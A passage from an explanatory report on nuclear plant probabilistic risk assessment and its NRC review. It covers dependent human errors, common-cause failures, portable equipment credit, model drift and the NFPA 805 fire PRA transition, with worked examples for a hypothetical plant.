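The same footnote calls the new term synonymous with "PRA quality" and "technical adequacy", which is hard to reconcile with the distinction. In 2020, a public commenter asked the NRC to correct the definition. Gilbertson and colleagues report that the staff replied that they determine acceptability for each application, considering the guidance and legal requirements that apply to it. A licensee therefore can't assume that a model accepted for one application will be accepted for another. The same was true of the plant studies of the 1990s, although the staff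 now examine much better evidence.

### Programmes that need no further approval

Some licensees ask for permission to use their PRA for a whole class of later decisions without returning to the NRC each time. Gilbertson and colleagues list five kinds of risk-informed programme: pipe inspection, sorting equipment by importance, test intervals, fire protection and repair times. As a programme relies more on the PRA, the licensee gains flexibility and the staff's initial review becomes more complex.

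The programme for repair times, known as risk-informed completion times, relies heavily on the PRA. When equipment covered by the programme fails, the licensee uses the model to calculate how long the plant can stay in that condition, instead of following a fixed limit such as 3 or 14 days. Under the industry's method, which the NRC has approved, the time runs out when the extra probability of core damage reaches 10 in a million or that of a large early release reaches 1 in a million. It can never exceed 30 days. The licensee must start taking precautions once the extra probability of core damage reaches 1 in a million.

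With one diesel out, the small plant's CDF rises by about 91 in a million per year. At that rate, the licensee would have to take precautions after 4 days. The calculated limit would be 40 days, but the programme caps it at 30. If the steam pump fails with probability 0.15, the limit is 13 days. If the pump is out of service along with the diesel, the CDF is 2,000 in a million per year and the limit is less than 2 days. The programme does not allow a licensee to enter such a condition by choice.

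The pump-room assumption now affects every diesel repair for the rest of the plant's life, and no reviewer sees the calculations beforehand. So the NRC tries to control the model itself. While it had no accepted way of reviewing new methods, it added a licence condition requiring plants that adopted the programme to get its approval before using any PRA method other than those it had already approved. Since 2020 the NRC has also made clear that a licensee has to complete a peer review of any upgrade, including any newly developed method, before using the upgraded model in one of these programmes.

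These controls apply to methods, but a licensee can change its results greatly without changing a method. Suppose the small plant starts the programme with a pump failure probability of 0.15 and later lowers it to 0.05 based on new test data. The allowed repair time rises from 13 days to 30. Updating data normally counts as maintenance, so the licensee would need neither a new peer review nor the NRC's approval. The 30-day cap limits the damage if the new figure is wrong. The other safeguards are the licensee's own procedure for updating the model and the NRC's inspectors.

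The federal rule on sorting equipment by importance requires the licensee to review its PRA and its classifications at least once every two refuelling outages. It also makes peer review of the PRA a legal requirement, not just one accepted way of satisfying the NRC. Under the fire protection programme, licensees can approve some of their own changes if the added CDF is below 0.1 in a million per year and the added LERF is below 0.01 in a million per year. These limits are a tenth of the levels at which the NRC calls an increase very small.

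The NRC is also extending this kind of freedom to newer designs. Licensees have long been able to make certain plant changes without approval if the changes meet fixed criteria. In Regulatory Guide 1.261, issued in June, the NRC (2026) endorsed a risk-informed way of evaluating such changes for plants that base their safety case on NEI's newer licensing method. The industry developed that method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

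Inspectors check licensees' later decisions after the fact. If a licensee has failed to meet a requirement or standard it should have met, they decide whether the failure is more than minor and, if so, how much it matters to safety. The NRC recently gave inspectors numerical thresholds and extra questions for the early part of this screening, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients. The NRC says it wants more objective and consistent decisions, and the firm expects the change may affect how quickly lower-risk problems leave the process. A modelling error may look minor under such thresholds because it has little effect on any one repair, even if the licensee relies on the model for years.

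## Defects that reviewers keep finding

Many of the modelling errors that NRC staff question today are old. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, which reviewed the NRC's first full-scale study of reactor risk, criticised the study's data, its treatment of common-cause failure and human error, and its reasons for setting aside fires and earthquakes. An NRC lecture on PRA still lists those criticisms among the field's technical challenges.

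In *Seismic PRA Peer Review Findings*, NRC analysts Fong and Pfefferkorn (2016) classified the faults that staff had found in licensees' answers to peer review findings. They altered their examples for illustration and gave no counts, so their paper is better evidence of which defects recur than of how often. Exelon's *Response to Request for Additional Information Regarding License Amendment Requests* (2020) covers one plant, the Clinton boiling water reactor in Illinois, in much more detail. Exelon, then the licensee, wanted to calculate its own repair times and sort the plant's equipment by importance, and it reran its model to answer several of the staff's questions.

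### Human errors that are not independent

Operators who misread a situation once are likely to go on misreading it. If a crew wrongly believes that the core has enough water, it will probably miss every later step meant to add more. But analysts estimate the probability of each human error separately, and PRA software multiplies these probabilities together unless someone marks the errors as linked. Without that link, the combined probability is too low, sometimes by a large factor.

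Suppose the small plant from the first section loses its normal cooling pumps once in 100 years. The crew can start a standby pump by hand or, failing that, connect the fire pumps. The crew fails at each task with probability 0.01, and for simplicity the equipment always works. The core overheats only if the crew fails at both tasks.

If the two errors are independent, the probability that the crew makes both is 0.0001. Analysts usually correct for dependence with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the NRC published in 1983. The analyst judges how closely the second action is tied to the first, for example whether the same people do both, soon after each other, in response to the same alarms. THERP then gives a formula for the probability of the second error once the crew has made the first. In the table, p is the probability of the second error on its own, 0.01.

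| Dependence | Formula | Chance of second error | Chance of both | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 6 in a million |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 15 in a million |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 50 in a million |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 in a million |

The small plant's CDF was 9 in a million before anyone considered this accident. With independent errors, the accident adds about a tenth to that. With moderate dependence, it becomes the plant's largest risk. In the formula, halving p for the second action barely changes the 0.15, so extra training on the fire pumps would help little. Giving the job to someone outside the control room, with a separate alarm, might reduce the dependence from moderate to low and cut the accident's risk from 15 in a million to 6.

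In a real model, the hard part is finding the linked human errors. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which software searches the combinations of failures that lead to core damage. Analysts treat the human errors in each combination as dependent unless they can justify otherwise. This produces thousands or tens of thousands of combinations to evaluate.

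The software keeps the list manageable by discarding any combination below a cut-off frequency. Clinton's analysts set the cut-off at 5 in a billion per year, and for the search they raised every human error probability to at least 0.1 so that the software would discard fewer combinations. Peer reviewers objected that the search could still miss important ones.

Suppose the small plant's accident also requires the failure of a very reliable backup system, with a probability of 1 in 100,000. During the search, the combination's frequency is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.00001, or 1 in a billion, so the software discards it and nobody considers the link between the errors. This omission hardly matters while the backup is available. But if the licensee takes the backup out for repair, the two errors are enough to damage the core, and the model puts the frequency at 1 in a million instead of 15 in a million.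 A licensee that uses its model to set repair times needs it to be accurate in these conditions.

When NRC staff asked about this, Exelon added the missing combinations, using the software's default dependence levels, which it considered pessimistic. With one outside power line and one diesel generator out of service, the increase in CDF from internal events went from 30 to 51 in a million per year. The allowed repair time fell only from 9.9 to 9.3 days, because fires added another 333 in a million to both totals. Exelon concluded that its original analysis was good enough. The small change supports that conclusion for repair times, but the internal events model appears to have missed up to two-fifths of the added risk for this outage, an error hidden by the large fire estimate.

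Four independent errors with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of 1 in 100 million, which few people would believe of any crew, so analysts set a minimum joint probability. The NRC's good-practice guidance suggests 1 in 100,000. Clinton's analysts used 1 in a million, or half that where the crew had more than 15 hours for one of the actions. EPRI has reported that there was no consensus on how to choose these values. Too low a minimum leaves real risk out of the model, while a high one applied everywhere overstates the risk from trivial accidents and distorts the ranking of equipment. When Exelon reran its original combinations with the NRC's higher minimum, the most affected repair time fell from 27.7 days to 26.2.

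EPRI published the final version of a different approach in 2025. Analysts group the actions that serve one safety goal or follow one set of procedures, and describe a single misunderstanding that would cause every action in the group to fail. They then add that misunderstanding to the fault tree as one event, much as they would a common-cause equipment failure. If the probabilities of misunderstanding are similar across the group, they use the lowest.

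Suppose that misunderstanding accounts for a fifth of each 0.01 probability in the small plant's accident, and slips in carrying out the task account for the rest. The shared event then has a probability of 0.002. Adding the 0.0001 for coincidence gives 0.0021, or 21 in a million per year, a little above THERP's moderate result. The method also allows for a crew that pursues the wrong goal. Thornsbury and colleagues recommend a probability of 0.0005 for this when the crew has less than an hour to recover, and a tenth of that when it has longer.

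### Equipment that fails together

Omitting common-cause failure makes the estimated core damage frequency (CDF) too low. Susquehanna's analysts left it out for their diesels in the 1990s. Later examples are narrower. In 2017 Clinton's analysts corrected their model by adding failures that would disable the coolers for two pump rooms together. For those failures, they also stopped assuming that operators could save the pumps by opening doors. They already didn't assume this when one cooler failed by itself.

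Fong and Pfefferkorn describe a licensee that used a "modified" version of a published common-cause method. The standard lists four acceptable methods, and analysts are expected to justify any other. The licensee called the matter a documentation issue with negligible impact. The staff wanted it to say whether the modification counted as an upgrade, which would need a focused-scope peer review. Until that review took place, the licensee could run the model with both the modified and the published method and report the difference. Modifying a method can raise or lower the result, and a reviewer cannot tell which without that comparison.

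### Success criteria from the wrong calculation

If a success criterion requires too little equipment, the model underestimates risk even when its failure probabilities are accurate. Requiring both diesels instead of one raised the small plant's CDF about twentyfold. These errors usually come from using a calculation made for a different plant, or from running a computer code outside the conditions where it works well.

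In one of Fong and Pfefferkorn's examples, analysts had concluded that the core would not need long-term water spray after a large pipe break. They appeared to have relied on MAAP, a fast, simplified code for simulating severe accidents. The peer reviewers pointed out that MAAP models steam as evenly spread across the fuel, so it overstates the water level around the fuel that produces the least power. They graded the requirement as met and noted that other plants' PRAs made the same assumption, but still asked the analysts to do more.

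The licensee replied that its main evidence was a separate set of design calculations, which showed that neither the fuel nor its metal cladding would melt. NRC staff accepted this answer as sufficient. This is a good way to repair the defect, because the second set of calculations did not share the weakness of the first. Citing the other PRAs would have shown only that the assumption was common.

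### Old data and linked uncertainty

Out-of-date failure data can bias a result in either direction, because equipment may have worn since analysts last collected records, or the plant may have replaced its worst parts. Reviewers of one PRA found ten-year-old equipment failure data from the plant and dated industry averages. The licensee answered that minor changes in failure rates would not be significant, and Fong and Pfefferkorn objected that it had not defined "minor". For the small plant, an increase from 2 to 10 diesel failures in 120 starts raised the CDF from 3 to 16 in a million. Analysts can correct the problem by updating the data, as Clinton's did in 2011 and 2017.

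Multiplying average inputs can also understate risk, as the first section showed for two diesels whose true failure rate might be 2% or 8%. The relative error is larger with three such diesels. Cubing the 5% average gives 0.000125, while averaging the cubes of 2% and 8% gives 0.00026, about twice as much. Specialists call this shared uncertainty the state-of-knowledge correlation, and ignoring it always biases the result downward.

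Clinton's application reported results that ignored it, and the plant's total CDF, about 87 in a million per year, was already close to the NRC's ceiling of 100. The staff asked how much it would change the results. For the internal events model, Exelon ran 50,000 simulated draws from the input distributions. The first attempt gave a mean far above the simple estimate, because some distributions were so wide that the software drew many probabilities greater than 1. After the analysts changed those distributions, the gap shrank to 1.5%. With the fire and earthquake models included, the effect raised the total CDF to 89 in a million.

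The correction was necessary, since no probability can exceed 1. But the analysts chose the new distributions after seeing an unwelcome result, so a reviewer would want to know which ones they changed and why. Repair times changed by no more than 3% in the cases Exelon tested, so this defect looks minor at Clinton.

### Hazards set aside too soon

Analysts may drop a flood from the model if operators would stop it in time. Under the standard, the control room must have some indication of the flood, operators must be able to isolate its source, and the action must be highly reliable. In an example from Fong and Pfefferkorn, analysts had dropped a flood by citing only the time operators had to act, and they could not justify that figure. The licensee agreed to put the flood back in the model and expected the impact to be minimal, but did not explain why. Wrongly dropping an accident always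 biases the total risk estimate downward, because the missing accident adds nothing to it.

If a plant's risk model omits a hazard, the remedy is to model it or add a pessimistic allowance for it. Exelon did the latter for earthquakes at Clinton, adding 6.4 in a million per year to each repair-time calculation, regardless of which equipment was out of service.

Pessimism in one part of a model can hide risk in another, however. If one of the small plant's diesels were certain to fail, the CDF would rise from 9 to 100 in a million, more than an elevenfold increase. If the licensee added a crude fire estimate of 100 in a million that had nothing to do with the diesels, the same failure would take the CDF from 109 to 200. That is less than double, so the diesel would no longer count as significant under the doubling test. It would still count under the other test, because its independent failures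 make up about 4% of the total, but a less important component might count under neither. Fong and Pfefferkorn list five recurring faults in licensees' answers, one of which is that licensees often described an assumption as conservative without checking its effect on comparisons.

### Credit for portable equipment

After the Fukushima accident, American licensees bought portable pumps and generators, known as FLEX equipment, that crews can wheel into place if the installed equipment fails. Licensees want their risk models to include this equipment. Including it can reduce the calculated risk a lot, but crews have never used most of it in a real accident, and there is little evidence that it is reliable.

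In 2015 a white paper proposed a streamlined method that set the chances of human error and equipment failure at 0.1 each. The NRC staff replied that no analysis or data supported the human error figure. In the small plant, a portable pump with those values would fail 19% of the time and cut the CDF from 9 to under 2 in a million. If the crew failed half the time, the CDF would be close to 5 in a million. In some of these accidents the same crew would already have failed to keep the steam pump running, so the dependence problem applies here as well.

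The owners' group for pressurized water reactors then collected test records from plants to estimate failure rates. In the NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020), the auditors list several weaknesses in a draft of that work:

- The group had no written definition of a failure. Some generators counted as having started successfully because battery charging cables were available, although nobody had confirmed that plant procedures required the cables to be there.
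- One test could satisfy both a monthly and a yearly requirement, so the records might count it twice.
- Some running time probably came from machines under little or no load, which may not reveal faults in cooling or engine controls.
- Some records dated from before plants had formally declared their equipment ready, when staff may not have reported failures consistently.

All four would make the equipment look more reliable than it is. For types with fewer than 50 starts or 100 running hours, the group had used a statistical method that relied heavily on engineering judgement. Idaho National Laboratory, which analyses reliability data for the NRC, also found an apparent formula error in four of the estimates. The group had not yet studied common-cause failure or how often the equipment is out for maintenance. The auditors thought the data would provide a robust basis if the group dealt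 with these concerns.

Clinton's analysts added portable equipment to their model in 2017. In the 2020 audit, the staff asked about the equipment's failure data, whether a maintenance mistake could leave it unusable without anyone noticing, and whether vague procedures might delay a crew's decision to use it.

### Models that drift from the plant

A PRA goes out of date whenever a licensee replaces a pump or rewrites a procedure. In 2011 analysts at the Clinton plant removed from their model an operator action that connected a third diesel to the plant's other electrical divisions. In 2014 they gave the action a new probability because a revised procedure allowed it. A mismatch between the model and the plant can make the model overstate or understate risk, and reviewers usually find it by comparing the model with current drawings and procedures.

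Clinton's full peer review took place in October 2009, and Exelon applied for its two programmes in April 2020. NRC staff asked what had changed in the internal events model since the review. Exelon listed 24 changes in four updates and classified them all as maintenance, so none needed a new peer review. Some only refreshed data. Others corrected logic errors, including one that had kept some transformer failures from carrying through properly to the accidents they could cause. The list also included the portable equipment and wider use of an existing method for estimating operators' misunderstandings.

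Exelon matched each change to an example in the standard, and most of the classifications look reasonable on their own. The one for portable equipment is the hardest to accept, because the analysts applied familiar fault trees and a familiar human reliability method to machines with little operating history. A series of small changes can also leave a model quite different from the one the peer reviewers examined, even if no single change counts as an upgrade.

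The licensee also has to show that its model can represent the equipment it wants to manage. Exelon's application for Clinton did not make clear which parts were missing from the model, so NRC staff asked. The model lacked the pressure instruments that open certain relief valves. Exelon proposed to treat an instrument failure as a failure of the valves, which overstates the effect.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

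Undocumented assumptions are troublesome because their bias is unpredictable. Reviewers notice numbers without sources and conclusions without calculations. In one example from Fong and Pfefferkorn, the model included a measure of uncertainty for the frequency of an initiating event, but nobody could find its source. The licensee promised to add the missing figures and said this would not affect its application. The staff wanted the basis for each figure and an assessment of its effect, because a documented figure could still be wrong.

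Another review team found that analysts had not considered whether ordinary equipment would survive the steam from a broken pipe outside the containment. The licensee replied that its flood model covered such breaks. Fong and Pfefferkorn accepted most of that answer, but noted that the licensee had not addressed another harsh condition that the NRC had added to the standard's list.

Licensees are also sometimes right to dispute a finding. One review team objected that it could find no record that analysts had checked a sample of minor accident sequences. The licensee answered that its analysts had checked them repeatedly while building the model and that the standard did not require a written record, and the NRC staff agreed.

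### Mistakes and unsettled methods

Some of these problems are clear failures to meet the standard, and the licensee can correct them. Others, sometimes on the same topic, come from questions on which specialists still disagree.

| Topic | A mistake | An unsettled question |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors | Multiplying probabilities without looking for links | Which dependence method and minimum value to use |
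| Common-cause failure | Leaving out a group of identical machines | Whether a modified estimation method is sound |
| Success criteria | Borrowing another plant's result without checking that it fits | How reactor coolant pump seals behave when they lose cooling |
| Portable equipment | Counting one test twice | How far to rely on judgement when tests are few |

A peer review team can confirm that a licensee has fixed a mistake, but it cannot settle a dispute over methods, such as how to treat dependence between human errors. Under the NRC's procedure, analysts first decide whether two errors are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between, and then estimate the cases in between. EPRI's method starts from shared causes instead. Until specialists agree, the practical check is a sensitivity study.

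Licensees have an incentive to describe the use of an unsettled method as a documentation problem, as in the "modified" common-cause case. Peer reviewers could not easily object until the NRC endorsed requirements for new methods in 2020.

### What has improved since 2020

The evidence since 2020 is patchy, but it suggests that licensees are fixing more of the correctable mistakes. In October 2014 an internal working group noted that no explicit guidance existed on closing peer review findings (NRC 2014). Clinton had closure reviews in 2018 and 2019, and by the time of its application only two internal events findings were still open, both about the search for dependent human errors. Stale data was no longer a major issue there, and correcting for linked uncertainty made little difference. One plant is not enough to show what is typical, and Clinton's owner, Exelon, had a large fleet and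 its own PRA specialists, so smaller licensees may do worse.

Dependence between human errors has proved harder to fix. A peer review of EPRI's new method in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws, according to Thornsbury and colleagues. But the reviewers wanted better documentation of how analysts identify shared causes, the core of the method, and more testing for earthquakes and other external hazards. EPRI is working through the open findings this year with pilot plants (EPRI, 2026).

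Reviewers also still find defects in how licensees model portable equipment and how they distinguish maintaining a model from upgrading it. Both problems matter more now that licensees use their models more often. According to an NRC status letter, licensees had applied to bring 71 reactor units into the programme that lets them calculate their own repair times, and the staff had approved 62 of them.

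## Fire risk models and the staff time their review takes

Fire is a large part of the risk at many plants, as it was in Exelon's recalculation for the repair at Clinton. The NRC had promised shorter reviews for peer-reviewed models, and it had the most trouble keeping that promise for fire models, because the methods were new and nearly half the country's reactors chose to use them at about the same time.

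### From Browns Ferry to NFPA 805

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama held a lit candle to a cable seal made of polyurethane foam to see whether air was leaking through it. The foam caught fire, and the fire damaged about 1,600 cables, many of them serving equipment the crew needed to shut the reactors down safely. Two pumps in separate rooms rarely fail together by chance, but if their cables share a tray, one fire can disable both.

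The NRC responded by issuing prescriptive rules in 1981. They require the licensee to physically protect either the main or the backup circuits for shutdown equipment where both pass through the same fire area. Many plants were already built by then, and their licensees asked for exemptions. The NRC (2009) explained in a letter to a senator that it had granted exemptions where a rule caused undue hardship without making the plant safer.

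Paul Gunter of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear thought the NRC's fire protection exemptions had gone too far, and cited the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey as an example in the NRC's *Briefing on NFPA 805 Fire Protection* (2011). In 1998 the NRC ordered the plant's owner to protect circuits in seven fire zones, and in 2001 Exelon, the new owner, reported that the work was complete. Two years later inspectors found one of the zones unprotected. Exelon was relying on workers to go into the plant during a fire and operate breakers and valves by hand. In 2011 the NRC approved exemptions for six of the seven zones. NRC staff said at the same briefing that they grant an exemption only where the plant remains suitably safe.

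In 2004 the NRC offered licensees another option, the National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 805. Under it, a licensee can follow fixed rules in some areas and use fire modelling and risk estimates in others. The regulation does not strictly require a fire PRA, but the NRC expected licensees to build one because they need it to make later changes on their own authority.

### The steps of a fire PRA

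Analysts start from the internal events model and work out which equipment in it each fire could disable. They divide the plant into compartments, list everything that could ignite, and trace the cables. A typical plant has about 1,000 ignition sources and, based on American experience, a fire about once every seven years.

Suppose the small plant from the first section has a room with ten electrical cabinets. A tray above them carries the cables for the outside power supply and both diesels. All the figures are invented.

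| Step | Assumption | Fires that get this far, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition | Each cabinet catches fire once in 10,000 years | 1,000 |
| Growth | One fire in ten gets hot enough to damage the cables | 100 |
| Cable damage | The fire brigade arrives too late three times in ten | 30 |
| Spurious operation and operator response | The steam pump is lost in about 11% of the remaining cases | 3.2 |

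Analysts usually estimate how often each cabinet ignites by dividing the frequency of cabinet fires at an average plant among the cabinets at theirs. To model the fire's growth, they use fire tests to estimate how much heat a burning cabinet gives off, and equations for flame height and hot gas to estimate how far the damage reaches. They then compare how long the cables would survive with how long the fire brigade needs to put the fire out.

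Burning cables can cut power. If their insulation fails and conductors touch, they can also send a signal that nobody gave, which analysts call spurious operation. Suppose the fire has a 0.3 chance of shutting the valve that feeds steam to the pump. An analysis of random failures could reasonably leave out that valve, because it hardly ever shuts by itself. The crew can reopen it by hand, but they may have to work in smoke without a reliable instrument, and they fail with probability 0.2. Together with the pump's ordinary failure probability of 0.05, this gives the 11% in the table. The room adds 3.2 in a million to the plant's CDF of 9 in a million.

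Analysts save effort by first assuming that any fire destroys everything in its compartment. Under that assumption, every fire in this room would shut the valve, and the estimate would be 240 in a million, more than twice the total CDF that the NRC normally accepts. More detailed analysis lowers the estimate about 75-fold, but a reviewer may have to check each refinement. If three fires in ten reached the cables instead of one in ten, the final estimate would triple. The D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, which relied more on analysis than on rebuilding, ran over 900 fire scenarios.

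### Two pilot plants and a queue

The first two licensees to make the transition were Progress Energy, for the single reactor at Shearon Harris in North Carolina, and Duke Energy, for the three at Oconee in South Carolina. *Current State of Licensee Efforts to Transition to National Fire Protection Association* (Abdel-Khalik, 2011), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the dates. Both licensees began work in the summer of 2005 and applied in May 2008. The NRC approved the Harris application in June 2010, after 25 months. It approved Oconee's in December 2010, after 31 months, during which Duke rewrote the application.

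NRC staff sent the pilot plants hundreds of formal questions. They also ran a separate process for general questions from the industry. NRC's *NFPA 805 FAQ Status and History* (2011) traces this process from July 2006. One of the first questions, about the order in which to screen plant changes, took two revisions and six months to close. By the end of 2011, the staff had settled about 40 technical issues this way.

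Alex Marion of NEI told the NRC briefing that the industry had expected 10 to 15 plants to make the change. Instead, licensees signed up 48 of the country's 104 reactors, including the four at the pilot plants. Many had unresolved problems with fire barriers, circuit failures or reliance on manual actions, and NFPA 805 gave them a way to deal with these. The NRC also offered enforcement discretion, agreeing not to penalise most existing fire protection violations while a licensee prepared its application and the staff reviewed it. Cook's licensee said it made the change mainly because the commissioners clearly preferred the new approach.

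The discretion was due to end six months after the second pilot approval, so about 25 applications were heading for the same deadline, 29 June 2011. In March of that year the staff told the commissioners in a paper, SECY-11-0033, that they could not handle that many at once. In his written vote on the paper, published by the NRC (2011), Commissioner William Magwood noted that the staff had underestimated both the complexity of the applications and the number of people needed to review them. With their existing reviewers, the staff would not finish the applications expected in 2011 and 2012 until the end of 2019, but with more reviewers they could finish by fiscal year 2016. They planned on two years for each review.

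The extra reviewers had to come from other work. Magwood objected to delaying research on fire PRA methods, a database of past fires, and experiments on short circuits in burning cables. He also argued that the reviews raised no safety issue, because the existing rules already protected the public. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, thought the change had made both pilot plants safer. The largest improvement at Harris supports him. This backup system for cooling the reactor coolant pump seals also lowered the risk from accidents unrelated to fire.

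*Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2011) records that the commissioners approved more reviewers and staggered applications, and asked the staff to aim for about one year per review after the first group. They barred the staff from taking people from reviews of equipment sorting. They did not explicitly protect the research that Magwood wanted to keep, although better data and methods might have shortened later reviews. That July the Federal Register (2011) carried a new policy that tied each licensee's enforcement discretion to its place in the queue.

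Applications fell behind schedule almost at once, and in December 2011 Jaczko counted four of the first eight as late or uncertain. The staff had received seven applications and accepted three for full review. To save time, they now used a standard application format, trained their reviewers, had a group of senior staff check reviews for consistency, and spent a week at each plant early in the review. Cook's licensee had studied the questions the pilot plants had received and expected only 40 to 50 of its own, but no formal questions had arrived yet.

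### Methods that nobody at the NRC had reviewed

In 2005 the NRC's research office and EPRI published a joint guide to fire PRA, NUREG/CR-6850. Two plants had tried parts of it, but neither had completed a fire PRA. The Advisory Committee called this a missed opportunity at the time. The guide was therefore first tried in full in the pilot plants' own licence requests. In 2011 Marion said that, with hindsight, the industry would have tested it separately first.

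Analysts who found the guide too pessimistic or incomplete developed alternatives. The guide's method for oil fires, as the staff had clarified it, suited the large pumps that feed water to the steam system. One vendor proposed a variant for pumps holding perhaps 5 to 50 gallons of oil. Another proposed changing how analysts estimate fires caused by welding or by combustible material left in a room. Some peer review teams accepted such methods, and NRC staff then asked the licensees to justify them.

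Paula Marino of Southern Nuclear, which was preparing an application for its Farley plant in Alabama, complained that a model could pass peer review and still fail to satisfy the NRC. She said the result might then depend on one reviewer's preference, and nobody could predict how long the review would take or what it would cost. Her complaint had some merit, because the NRC had said since 2004 that following its guide would spare licensees an in-depth review.

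Jack Grobe, a senior NRC manager, replied that the staff would "never abdicate its responsibility for making safety decisions to an industry peer review committee". He added that others in the industry had disagreed with some of the methods that peer reviewers approved. The second argument is stronger, since peer reviewers had hardly any accepted practice to judge these methods against.

The NRC and the industry settled the dispute in stages. The industry set up a panel to examine new fire methods, and an NRC employee attended its meetings so that the staff would know about new methods before reviewing requests that used them. The NRC also wrote a limit into the licences of plants that adopted NFPA 805. When one of these plants changes its fire protection without asking the NRC first, it may use only methods from its peer-reviewed fire PRA, methods the NRC has approved, or methods that demonstrably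 overstate the risk. The 2020 requirements for newly developed methods then gave reviewers criteria for judging them. The NRC now also bars licensees from citing a general technical report in a licence request until the staff have approved the report.

### Whether the estimates were too high

Licensees argued that fire PRAs exaggerated risk, and some of their reasons were sound. Many records of past fires were decades old and did not show how serious the fires had been. Analysts had counted some doubtful cases as half an event each. The joint guide's human error values for fires were deliberately pessimistic, and the NRC and EPRI were still working on guidance for realistic ones in 2012 (NRC 2012). Marion also pointed out that plants had put out nearly all their recorded fires within 20 minutes. This is weaker evidence, because the risk comes from the few fires that get out of control, and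 some cables can fail in less than 20 minutes.

The guide's method could also err in the other direction. Suppose the average plant has 0.03 cabinet fires a year and the small plant has 300 cabinets. The method then assigns each cabinet a frequency of one fire in 10,000 years. If the plant had 600 cabinets, each would get half that frequency, so the plant's total would stay the same even though twice as many cabinets could catch fire. Abdel-Khalik noted that the method overestimates fires at plants with little equipment of a given type and underestimates them at plants with a lot.

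Neither pilot plant had quantified the uncertainty in its fire results. The analysts blamed their software, which surprised the committee. Without that calculation, nobody could tell how much of a high estimate came from pessimistic assumptions and how much from uncertainty about the true value. The committee judged the guide sound enough for the transition and thought the staff could approve plants whose models kept some pessimistic simplifications. It was more worried about later decisions, especially those that licensees make themselves by comparing small changes in risk. It also warned against expecting better fire records to lower the estimates for electrical cabinets by much.

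A pessimistic fire model can distort decisions about other equipment. Farley has one steam-driven pump and two electric ones for feeding its steam generators. Marino explained that the fire results depended almost entirely on the steam-driven pump, while the internal events results depended on all three. A licensee that looked only at fire might neglect the electric pumps. NRC staff said they dealt with this by having licensees rank equipment for each hazard separately before ranking it for all hazards together. Separate rankings work for sorting equipment but not for calculating repair times, because that calculation needs a single total. A large fire estimate can then hide other errors, as it did at Clinton.

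Some critics thought the models were not cautious enough. NC WARN (2010), a campaign group in North Carolina, objected that the pilot plants were relying on fire models nobody had checked, although NFPA 805 requires analysts to check them against tests or other accepted models. The NRC and EPRI had published such checks for selected models in 2007. The Advisory Committee had NC WARN's comments when it endorsed the guide. But a model that passes a check in one kind of room may still give wrong results in another, so reviewers have to look at how each plant used it.

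Cook's analysts told the commissioners about a crowded area where power supplies for both sets of safety equipment stood close together. Under the old rules, the licensee had to assume that a single fire would destroy the whole room. Detailed modelling showed that no single fire would disable both sets, so the licensee avoided a major modification. Commissioner George Apostolakis, a PRA specialist, said a result like that is a red flag for a regulator and needs close scrutiny. Gunter preferred a barrier that had passed a fire test. He doubted that the NRC could enforce its rules if a case came down to an argument over competing models.

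The dispute over realism ended in a compromise. The NRC accepted pessimistic estimates for the transition, while it and EPRI kept improving the fire records and the guidance. Licensees that wanted lower estimates could do more detailed work, which the NRC would review.

### Counting modifications before they existed

Many licensees planned to reduce fire risk by rerouting cables or adding equipment, and they wanted the NRC to judge the plant as it would be afterwards. Suppose the small plant's licensee promises to move one diesel's cables out of the tray above the cabinets. That diesel would then survive the fire and fail only 5% of the time, so the room's contribution would fall from 3.2 in a million to less than 0.2 in a million. The risk stays at the higher figure until the licensee moves the cables.

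The interval could be long. Oconee's plan included a new protected water system that would also help after a tornado or a steam pipe break. A year after the NRC approved Oconee's transition, its staff still described the system as a proposal. Cook also applied before making its modifications, but they were small: changing the wiring for ten valves and returning two carbon dioxide fire suppression systems from manual to automatic operation.

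Several safeguards apply during the interval. To qualify for enforcement discretion, a licensee had to put temporary measures in place for the weaknesses it found, such as fire watches or tighter control of welding. The NRC can also make a promised modification a condition of the licence amendment. A licensee that wants to change its fire protection without approval has to base the risk calculation on the plant as it stands, so it cannot offset a new risk with equipment it has not installed. Some licensees avoided the problem by finishing their modifications before they applied.

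### Review hours and fees

The NRC publishes typical staff hours and durations for its reviews, which help licensees estimate their fees. For 803 licence amendments of all kinds, the median is 184 hours of staff time and 9.6 months. A February 2022 edition gave similar figures, 195 hours and 9.8 months. An ordinary risk-informed request probably takes more than the median, because the sample includes many simple amendments.

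| Review | Staff hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Licence amendment, median | 184 | 9.6 months |
| Increase in a reactor's power, median of four cases | 1,301 | 10.2 months |
| Licence renewal, NRC's target | Under 14,000 | 12 months for one recent case |
| Fire transition, pilot plants | Not published as a total | 25 and 31 months |
| Fire transition, planned for later plants | Not published as a total | 24 months |

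The best clue to how long a fire transition review takes is Grobe's remark that the staff expected to save about two staff-years on the next seven applications, compared with the pilots. He probably meant two staff-years on each. If a staff-year is about 1,500 hours of review work, the expected saving was about 3,000 hours per application, the time needed to review 16 ordinary amendments. If he meant two staff-years across all seven, it was over 400 hours per application, more than twice the median for an amendment. Each review also needed specialists in fire PRA, fire modelling, fire protection, electrical circuits and safe shutdown, so the NRC could not assign just any available engineer.

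Licensees pay for reviews by the hour. At an illustrative rate of $300 an hour, the median amendment review would cost about $55,000, and a 3,000-hour review would cost $900,000. In 2011 Marion said licensees could not be certain what an NRC review of a fire application would cost. Gunter reported that the industry had called the combined cost of the risk analysis and the licensing process "frighteningly high".

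Plants also needed staff time for inspections after approval. In 2011 the NRC carried out its first full inspection under the new programme, at the Harris plant. Progress Energy spent about 25 person-weeks supporting it, compared with about 15 for a conventional fire inspection at its Brunswick plant. The company expected the gap to shrink, partly because both sides had sent extra people to learn.

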